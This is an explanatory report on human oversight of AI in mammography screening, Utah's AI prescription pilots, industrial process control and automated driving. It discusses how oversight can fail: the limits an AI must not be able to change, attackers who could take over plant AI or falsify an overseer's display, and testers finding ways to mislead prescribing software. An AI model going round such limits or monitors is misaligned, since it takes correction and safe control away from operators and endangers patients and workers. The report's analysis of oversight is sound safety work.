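The best evidence on removing a human reader comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening in Sweden. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in 2021 and 2022 and assigned them to two equal groups (HealthDay, 2026). The analysis excluded 19 women. Participants did not know which group they were in.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman, but under the protocol, radiologists were to recall the 1% with the highest risk unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

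Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. These cancers are the best available sign of what the readers missed.

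| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than a fifth. The trial succeeded, because the ratio between the groups was 0.88 and the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, stayed below that limit. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports the same result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial rules out a large increase without establishing a reduction.

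The evidence for a difference in sensitivity is stronger. The clinical reference service epocrates reports a p-value of 0.031, so a gap this large would be unusual if the two methods were equally sensitive. The gap comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment. Other women may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them, particularly as 68 of the cancers in the AI group had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, compared with 45 in the control group. The trial did not measure deaths.

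ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, has highlighted a finding of 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, according to Femtech Insider. The difference, 43 cases compared with 59, could be due to chance.

### What MASAI shows about removing a reader

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with the software, 1.15 per woman compared with 2.07 without it. For 100,000 women, that is about 92,000 fewer readings, or 1,840 hours of work for radiologists who read 50 an hour. Countries such as the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, have no second reading to eliminate.

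MASAI supports using one radiologist instead of two for most readings. It provides no direct evidence for using none, because a radiologist read every image. The AI group had both the sorting and the marks on the images, so the trial cannot separate their effects, and it did not test the sorting alone, which a hospital might choose to copy. The trial also involved only one product in one country.

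Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023, came closer to testing software alone. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. The two radiologists together found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the software found 261, and the software alone would have found 246. This suggests that software can match two radiologists at choosing which mammograms need a closer look. But radiologists discussed the flagged mammograms before recalling anyone, so people still decided which women needed more tests.

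### Prescriptions without a clinician in Utah

Utah is testing AI prescribing, removing the last clinician from the process in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company that is testing a product. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The software compares the label with a national prescription database. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support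 a renewal, the software approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

The software must pass the case to a Utah-licensed physician if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, the case is too complex or the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. But the doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic sends the renewal to the shared database but leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors.

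Utah has since approved more pilots. Legion Health's software renews some psychiatric prescriptions and must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health went beyond renewals in September 2026, with software that issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only creams and other topical treatments for adults, excludes severe acne and limits the software to pre-approved treatments.

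| Pilot | Physician approves each prescription first | Physician reviews each one afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% required | Random sample, monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Sample, weekly |

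The change to Doctronic's first stage appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement because 250 problem-free renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about renewals of blood thinners. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

Even so, 250 cases are few. If physicians found no serious error in any of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). The later checks are weaker at catching rare errors. Suppose the software makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals and handles 10,000 renewals a month. A 5% sample would have a 60% chance of missing all ten of a month's errors, and a 10% sample would have a 35% chance. The pilot would then depend on pharmacists, patients and the company's automated monitoring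 to catch the errors.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in these pilots carries the name of a licensed physician. Utah's office presents that physician as the accountable practitioner, and injured patients can still sue. Companies must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves.

Under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a physician merely for relying on the software as the named prescriber, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient. Yet the office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". In the final stage, most renewals would carry the name of a physician who had never looked at them and whom the state had largely agreed not to discipline. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that give people responsibility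 without the power to prevent harm, and this is a clear example. An operator would do better to name the person who sets the rules for the software and can suspend it.

Utah can't waive federal law. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes Sara Gerke, a law professor, who asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission first. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the refill programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This leaves the state's review as the main check before patients use the product, and does not mean the FDA has found the product safe.

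### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah was still in its first stage after seven months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time.

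For every 1,000 renewal requests, the software would approve 720. The first physician would question about 65 of these approvals, and the second would agree with the software on about 43 of those, leaving about 22 that neither physician supported. The software would send the other 280 requests to a physician, who would consider about 87 of these referrals too cautious.

Doctronic's own physicians produced these figures, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a relevant illness, the reviewers might not have known about it. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also discusses whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. Reviewers with that record could catch omissions that aren't apparent from the chat alone.

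Doctronic's agreement rate would miss the 98% threshold that Utah set for Legion, even after the second opinion. That may not count against Doctronic. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another. If physicians reviewing psychiatric refills disagree with one another equally often, they would have to accept the software's judgment more readily than a colleague's for Legion to reach 98%. A very high agreement rate may therefore mean that reviewers have stopped checking.

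The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its last detailed update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after launch. By then, neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to mislead the software might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

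### Whether a clinician must approve every output

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because the dose may need changing, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. Patients who keep refilling without reassessment can stay on a poor treatment for years. The board also objected that it had learned of the pilot only after the software was in use.

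The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every refill and that the software had to cover the points the board had listed. This answered the immediate worry but not the objection to the later stages, when no physician will approve the refill first. The board could not stop the pilot because its role is advisory. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

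John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine depends on judgment, context and accountability as well as on the right answer. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such systems should have to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors.

Supporters compare the software with ordinary practice. In its proposal, Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. A patient waiting for a signature may also run out of medicine. In an opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), the physician Robert Wachter doubts that bypassing the physician would be any riskier if the tool has passed rigorous assessment and certification.

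Much of the disagreement comes down to how good the software is compared with its reviewer. Suppose a reviewer notices half of the software's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs:

| Software's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors introduced per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 9 |
| 2% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 10 |

At an error rate of 10%, the review is clearly worthwhile. At 0.5%, it does more harm than good if all the errors are equally serious. Experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

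But errors are rarely equally serious. A physician who wrongly questions a refill of allergy tablets causes a short delay, while one who catches a dangerous dose of a blood thinner may save a life. Doctronic's list originally included two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, whose safe dose can depend on how well the kidneys work. It makes sense to keep requiring a physician's approval for such drugs, and to give that physician the kidney results, until a much larger record shows that the software handles them safely. Reviewing afterwards is easier to defend for an acne cream.

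In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs low risk but warns of scope creep. Utah moved from refills to first prescriptions within a year, and its officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, which it left off its first list for safety reasons. Each addition changes how much harm a mistake could do, so a good record with tablets should not by itself exempt injections from a physician's approval.

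## Assigning people to industrial automation

Few industrial decisions leave time for a person to review them first, as a physician can review a prescription before the pharmacist fills it. Control software may adjust a valve every few seconds, and a robot arm may replan its path several times a minute. People therefore do much of their oversight in advance, by deciding what the machine must never do and preventing anyone from loosening those limits.

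### Who holds which duty

| Post | Main duty | What they can change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Machine builder | Assesses the machine's risks and builds in the limits | The design |
| Integrator | Combines machines, sensors and software into a working cell or plant | Layout and safety settings, until handover |
| Plant owner | Provides staff, training, maintenance and testing | Whether the plant runs at all |
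| Functional safety manager | Makes sure a competent person does each safety task and records it | Changes that affect safety, if the company gives the post a veto |
| Independent assessor | Judges whether the safety system is good enough | Nothing in operation, but can refuse to endorse start-up |
| Control-room operator | Watches the process and responds to alarms | Targets within the limits; can switch off the AI or shut the plant down |
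| Maintenance worker | Tests and repairs equipment, including safety devices | Can bypass a safety device for a limited time, with a permit |

One company can hold several of these roles without realising it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), treats a group of machines that work as a whole as a single machine. An integrator who combines an arm, a conveyor and a camera is therefore the manufacturer of the cell, even if other firms made every part. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also the manufacturer.

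Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects, so a factory can also become a manufacturer later. This would happen if it installed software that doubled the arm's speed, a change the builder had not planned for, and the cell then needed another scanner wired into its safety controller.

Duties are easily lost when the plant's staff take over from the integrator's engineers. The guide to roles and responsibilities from the 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, has a separate table on handover. For a system with AI, the integrator should hand over the limits, the assumptions behind them, the testing schedule and instructions for running without the AI.

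Maintenance workers are often the people most exposed to the machine, because their job involves going behind the guards. If a machine has to run with a guard open, EU law normally requires a special mode that disables all other modes and allows dangerous movements only while the worker holds down a control. An AI planner must therefore be unable to move the arm in that mode. For robots, ISO 10218 also limits the speed under manual control to 250 millimetres a second. Maintenance workers can also endanger others, for instance by forgetting to remove the bypass after testing a shut-off valve, so each permit needs an end time and a second person to check.

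### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment by someone independent of the work under assessment. The higher the safety integrity level (SIL), the more independent the assessor has to be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from a Japanese automation company that sells this service, sets out the rule:

| SIL | Minimum | Preferred in some cases |
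|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | |

The standard favours the stricter option if the design is complex or new, or if the company has little experience with similar designs. A safety function that uses machine learning will often meet all three conditions, so at SIL 2 the company will probably need a separate department.

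According to Omron, which makes automation equipment, a company's own specialists can count as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small firm may need an outsider even at SIL 1, if everyone qualified worked on the design.

Chemical plants often follow IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard. ABB describes it as more relaxed because it does not base the assessors' required independence on the SIL or the consequences of failure. It requires at least one senior, competent assessor from outside the design team. A contract should therefore name the standard that governs the assessment.

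The assessor must finish at least one assessment before start-up, which is when the plant first contains anything dangerous. The owner keeps final responsibility even if it hires someone else to do the work. Yokogawa offers to assess safety systems from any manufacturer and also sells AI that controls plants, so a customer buying both should ask whether the assessors and the AI's developers report to different managers.

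### Putting AI inside fixed limits

Engineers rarely try to prove that a complex model will always behave safely. They let it control the process and surround it with simpler equipment that they can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the principle in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. In a chemical plant it typically works like this:

1. The AI reads the sensors and chooses a setting, such as how far to open a valve.
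2. A conventional program checks the setting and cuts it back if it is outside the allowed range or changes too fast.
3. The ordinary control system carries out the setting and sounds an alarm if the process drifts.
4. A separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, shuts the process down at a fixed limit.
5. A mechanical device, such as a relief valve, protects the equipment if all the electronics fail.

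The AI must not be able to alter the safety system. Similarly, the European Union's machinery rules require the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

In an example with invented figures, AI controls the feed and cooling of a reactor whose pressure must never exceed 12 bar. If the cooling fails, the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a second. The safety system takes five seconds to close the feed valve, during which the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar, and the material already inside adds another 0.4 bar as it reacts. The gauge may also read 0.1 bar too low. Together these come to 1 bar, so the safety system must shut off the feed, or *trip*, at 11 bar or below.

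The engineers set the trip at 11 bar and an alarm at 10, and let the AI choose any target pressure from 8 to 9.5. If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the trip to find the cause. If the cooling fails, the operator has only ten seconds, which is probably too little time to help, so the trip has to work without the operator.

No one in this plant approves the AI's individual decisions. The important human decision is to set the trip pressure at 11 bar, and someone has to defend that limit. Higher pressure may mean more output, so a production manager might ask to raise the trip to 11.5 bar. The pressure could then reach 12.5 bar after a cooling failure. The functional safety manager should be able to refuse the request, and the control-room operator should not have a password that allows changes to the limit.

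The AI can also make the pressure limit inadequate without changing it. Suppose it uses a richer feed to improve output, and the richer mixture makes the pressure rise twice as fast when cooling fails. The pressure then reaches 12.5 bar again, even with the trip still set at 11. The engineers must therefore limit the feed as well as the pressure, and recheck the calculation whenever the AI starts to run the plant in a new way.

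Someone should also count how often the safety shut-off trips. Suppose it fails 0.5% of the times it is needed, like the one on the fuel tank. If it has to act once in five years, it will fail to stop an overpressure once in 1,000 years on average. If the AI runs the process closer to the limit and the shut-off has to act once a year, it will fail once in 200 years. The risk is then five times higher, but a plant manager might see the extra trips as proof that the safety system works.

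Sharma and Pursiainen would call this arrangement "human in command", because people set the limits within which the AI operates. But a plant also needs people to maintain those limits for as long as it runs, which the label doesn't cover.

### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, has used AI to control part of a distillation column in Yokkaichi since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the article.

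The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score. It trained on a simulator built from the plant's data. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its actions or see a clear energy saving. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it controlled the valves directly. Fixed rules limit its settings, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still work, and operators can switch it off.

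In early 2022 the AI ran the column for 35 days. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. At the old rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. The system then kept working through a year in which seasonal outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40%. This is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant will be smaller.

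The operators did not trust the AI at once. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop it. The AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and six months of reading its recommendations had evidently not prepared them for all of these. The written procedure should let operators switch back to ordinary control without asking permission, and require an explanation only afterwards. Switching back uses some extra steam, but waiting for permission could do much more harm if the AI really has gone wrong.

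The AI has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Control Global. This is good evidence that it controls the column reliably, but weak evidence that it is safe, because four years is only about 35,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failure in that time, the true rate of such failures could be as high as one in 11,700 hours (at 95% confidence). SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, so ENEOS was right to keep its conventional safety system.

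### Later deployments

| Site | What the AI does | What operators do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan, since 2022 | Controls two valves on one column | Can switch it off | 40% less steam for level control |
| Aramco, Fadhili, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Several agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas | Intervene much less often than before | 10–15% less steam and amine, about 5% less power |
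| Evonik Oxeno, Germany and Belgium, 2026 | Recommends settings | Decide whether to use them | About 6% less steam per unit of product, over 8.8% less CO₂ |
| Borouge International, Abu Dhabi, 2026 | Agents respond to abnormal situations | Oversee a larger part of the plant | Proof of concept; potential gains in efficiency and reliability |

Fadhili is the closest successor to the Japanese column, with the same learning method and supplier. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes the savings as initial results from an evaluation still under way. Amine is the chemical that absorbs the acid gases.

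At Evonik Oxeno, the operator still makes every decision. The company trained its models on more than a million simulated operating states, and the models recommend efficient settings within seconds, Evonik reported in November 2026. The steam saving is much smaller than at the plant in Japan, but the two plants make different products and their companies measured the savings against different baselines, so the difference does not show that a plant saves more by removing the operator's approval.

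Borouge's trial gives AI a more sensitive job than the routine task ENEOS chose. The agents in Honeywell's Experion Cognition handle abnormal situations, traditionally the main reason for having an operator. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the system can widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

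That could help an industry whose experienced operators are retiring. But the same inexperienced operator, now covering more equipment, has to take over if the agents fail or someone switches them off. A plant should staff each shift so that it could run the plant without the AI, or treat losing the AI as a reason to shut down.

### What the cyber agencies advise

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, and states that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

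The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect companies to use language models mainly in business systems, on data exported from the plant, and to use simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. Anyone buying AI agents for a control room should therefore ask whether the agents use a language model and, if so, which of its outputs can affect equipment such as valves.

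The agencies also want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. Taken literally, this would rule out the Japanese column, where nobody approves the valve movements. But they recognise that problems can escalate before an operator notices them, and for AI that actively changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when to bring in a person. This is compatible with letting AI act alone within a normal range, and more realistic than asking an operator to approve thousands of adjustments.

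CISA and its partners add several duties that a conventional safety system does not cover:

- The owner decides in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant returns to non-AI control.
- Engineers add the AI's possible failures to existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.
- The contract lets the operator disable AI features and requires the supplier to report signs that the AI may give bad advice or act inappropriately.
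- The plant sends data out to the AI where possible, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the control network.

Sending data outwards works well for a system like Evonik's, which only makes recommendations. An AI that controls valves needs a connection back into the plant, and the owner has to make sure that an attacker who takes over the AI cannot reach the safety system.

### What the safety standards allow

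Since its first edition in 1998, IEC 61508 has recommended against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, but it does not ban AI generally. A designer who uses a technique that the standard recommends against must justify it during safety planning and agree the reasons with the independent assessor. In practice, this gives the assessor much of the power to decide whether AI may be used in a safety function.

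A third edition has been in preparation for years, with publication plans pointing to 2026 or 2027. Contracts should name the edition they rely on. Separate committees are dealing with AI in more detail. Their first result, ISO/IEC TR 5469, appeared in 2024 and sorts uses of AI by how closely they are connected to a safety function:

- AI makes decisions within the safety function.
- AI supports the safety function without deciding anything, for example by diagnosing faults.
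- AI helps engineers develop the safety function but plays no part once it is running.
- AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- AI is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

The AI in the reactor example is outside the safety function but can affect it, because it influences how often the trip has to act. A camera that stops a robot when it detects a person is part of the safety function. Sharma and Pursiainen note that TR 5469 also covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls, as in the reactor. TR 5469 also addresses whether existing safety standards are enough for the particular AI technology or developers need additional methods.

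TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a supplier who claims to "comply" with it has promised very little. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples. The committees were still drafting it in 2025, so a buyer should check which version a supplier has used.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the company that makes the robot, and Part 2 is for the integrator who builds the cell. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. It also applies the word "collaborative" to applications rather than robots, because an arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife. The integrator must therefore assess the tool, the workpiece and the layout along with the arm. The standard also sets performance requirements for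 safety functions, which still apply when a function uses AI.

### The supervisor of a mobile machine

These arrangements assume that the dangerous equipment stays in one place. Driverless forklifts and other autonomous mobile machines meet people in different places, and the EU's machinery rules create the post of *supervisor* for the person responsible for supervising such a machine. The *supervisory function* is the device that sends the supervisor information and accepts a few commands.

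The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. A forklift's supervisor therefore can't use the supervisory function to steer the forklift around a fallen box, whereas a Waymo remote assistant can suggest a path around an obstacle. The machine's control system must still perform its safety functions when it receives a remote command, so an order to start should not move a forklift into a person it has detected.

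The European Union requires the device to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and to alert them to dangerous situations that require intervention. But it defines supervision as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch all the time. The machine needs a working connection to run, but that connection does not guarantee that a supervisor is present. The rules set no qualification for supervisors and no maximum number of machines for each one. If 20 forklifts each send three alerts an hour and each alert takes two minutes, handling them would take up all of two supervisors' time. The employer has to calculate how many supervisors are needed, because the regulation covers only the machine's design.

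One provision allows the supervisory function to accept commands only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this blocks a remote stop when the camera fails, which may be when the supervisor most wants one. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by making the machine stop automatically whenever the camera or a protective device fails.

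### When the AI itself detects people

The reactor is safe because a pressure gauge can measure the danger without a model of the process. Detecting people is harder, because a laser scanner can reliably detect that something is close but cannot distinguish a person from anything else. This is usually enough, since the machine can stop for anything that comes close.

When a driverless forklift collects a pallet, it has to ignore its scanner in that direction for the last two metres, because the scanner would treat the pallet as an obstacle. If a worker is crouching beside the pallet, an AI camera may be the only device that can distinguish the worker from the pallet.

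A plant can sometimes restore a simple limit, such as a lower speed. Slowing the forklift from 2 metres a second to 0.3 reduces the energy of an impact by a factor of 44 and adds less than six seconds to each pickup. But even a slow forklift can crush someone between the pallet and a wall. Fencing off the pickup bay would remove that danger. Under EU law, an autonomous machine can work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.

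Adding an AI camera to a working scanner is much safer than replacing the scanner. If either device can stop the forklift, the scanner still protects anyone the camera misses, and the camera's false alarms only cause delays. The scanner gives less protection if the camera can also shorten the scanner's range. Suppose a plant lets the camera cut the range from 3 metres to 1 metre in aisles that look empty, to avoid needless stops. A forklift travelling at 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs about 1.9 metres to stop. If the camera has missed someone, the forklift will hit them at about 1.7 metres a second. The camera is then part of the safety function, even if the supplier calls it an efficiency feature.

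If the plant can't use a fence, a slower speed or an independent sensor, the AI itself has to meet the required SIL or performance level, and few companies could collect enough evidence to show that it does. A frozen model may be exempt from the rule that self-evolving safety components need an outside assessment, but the European Union separately lists protective devices that detect people. Until harmonised standards cover AI detection, the manufacturer of a frozen model will probably need an outside assessor too.

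If a forklift's cameras miss a worker, the forklift will reach the worker before a control-room operator can intervene, so the oversight duties have to go to people who can act earlier. The machine builder states the lighting, clothing and postures for which the detection has passed its tests. The plant owner keeps the site within those conditions, and maintenance workers clean and test the cameras. The functional safety manager investigates every near miss and needs the authority to take the forklifts out of service the same day, because others with the same detection model may miss the same worker.

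## Checking that the person can do the job

A company can give someone the duty to stop a forklift, question a scan result or take the wheel, and still have no working safeguard. The person can prevent harm only if four conditions hold:

- They can see the problem, using information that does not depend on the AI being right.
- They have time to understand it and act before anyone gets hurt.
- They have the authority and the means to change what happens.
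- They have reason to doubt the machine, so that they actually check it.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar list from Sterz and colleagues (2024). An overseer needs knowledge of the system and the power to intervene, but also self-control, which fatigue, intoxication or a threat can take away, and the motivation to do the job properly. Time is not a separate item, although overseers in driving and in factories often lack it. Ditz and colleagues also warn that attackers could target the oversight itself. An attacker who alters the readings on an overseer's screen can hide a problem completely.

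An overseer stops an error only if all four conditions hold for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer can see 90% of a system's errors, has enough time in 80% of those cases, has working controls in 95% of the cases where there is enough time, and is suspicious enough to use them in 70% of the cases where they work. The overseer then stops only 48% of the errors, even though none of the four figures is below 70%.

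Operators who have formal authority to override a system may still not use it. The EDPS points out that they may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. An auditor can learn more by asking whether anyone has ever stopped the system by mistake, and what happened to them, than by reading the job description.

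### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why capable people so often fail in these roles. Designers automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable. They then leave operators with the parts that could not be automated and also ask them to monitor the automation.

People are bad at that kind of watching, and there is less to see as the automation improves. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

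Taking over from the machine is hard because skills fade without practice, and the operator gets less practice as the machine does more of the work. Yet the machine usually hands over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running. The operator also needs to know what state the process is in, which takes time to work out.

Checking the machine's decisions may be no easier. If a computer decides faster than a person or weighs more factors, the operator can't repeat the calculation and can only judge whether the answer looks plausible. The operators at the Japanese chemical plant were in this position when they phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

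Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the largest investment in training. But companies have an incentive to cut training as the workload falls.

### Handing back a car at motorway speed

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. When the car meets something it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means stopping. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre.

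*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take back control. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. In the studies where researchers recommended a warning time, takeover took an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning was on average 6 seconds longer than that.

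At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second. If it keeps that speed until the driver or the ADS brakes, the timeline looks like this:

| Time after the request | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | The average driver starts to steer or brake | 98 metres |
| 4 seconds | The car must have stepped up its warning | 144 metres |
| 8.7 seconds | Average warning time that researchers recommend | 312 metres |
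| 10 seconds | The car may start to stop by itself | 361 metres |
| 19 seconds | The car is stationary, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | 524 metres |

Ten seconds is therefore enough for the average driver, but some people take much longer. Average times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the car would already have stopped after 19.79 seconds. A first movement of the wheel also doesn't prove that the driver understands the scene. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, had low awareness of what was happening around them.

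People do not reliably react faster when a situation is more dangerous. Liang and colleagues found that urgent situations generally produce quicker responses. But in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator experiment with 30 participants, reaction time averaged 3.12 seconds and did not vary significantly with visibility, distance to the car in front or that car's acceleration. In *Highly automated driving*, the main factor in whether drivers avoided a collision after taking over was working memory, which a driving test does not measure.

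A much longer warning does not always help, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues prefer that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a margin. This is promising, but the prediction has to be right for slow drivers, because they are the ones at risk.

Because drivers may be slow to take over, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, and to stop if nobody takes over. The remaining danger is that it may stop in a live lane. The original rule allowed only 60 km/h, and RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes that version as mainly a traffic jam assistant. A stationary car is much less surprising in a traffic jam than on a fast motorway.

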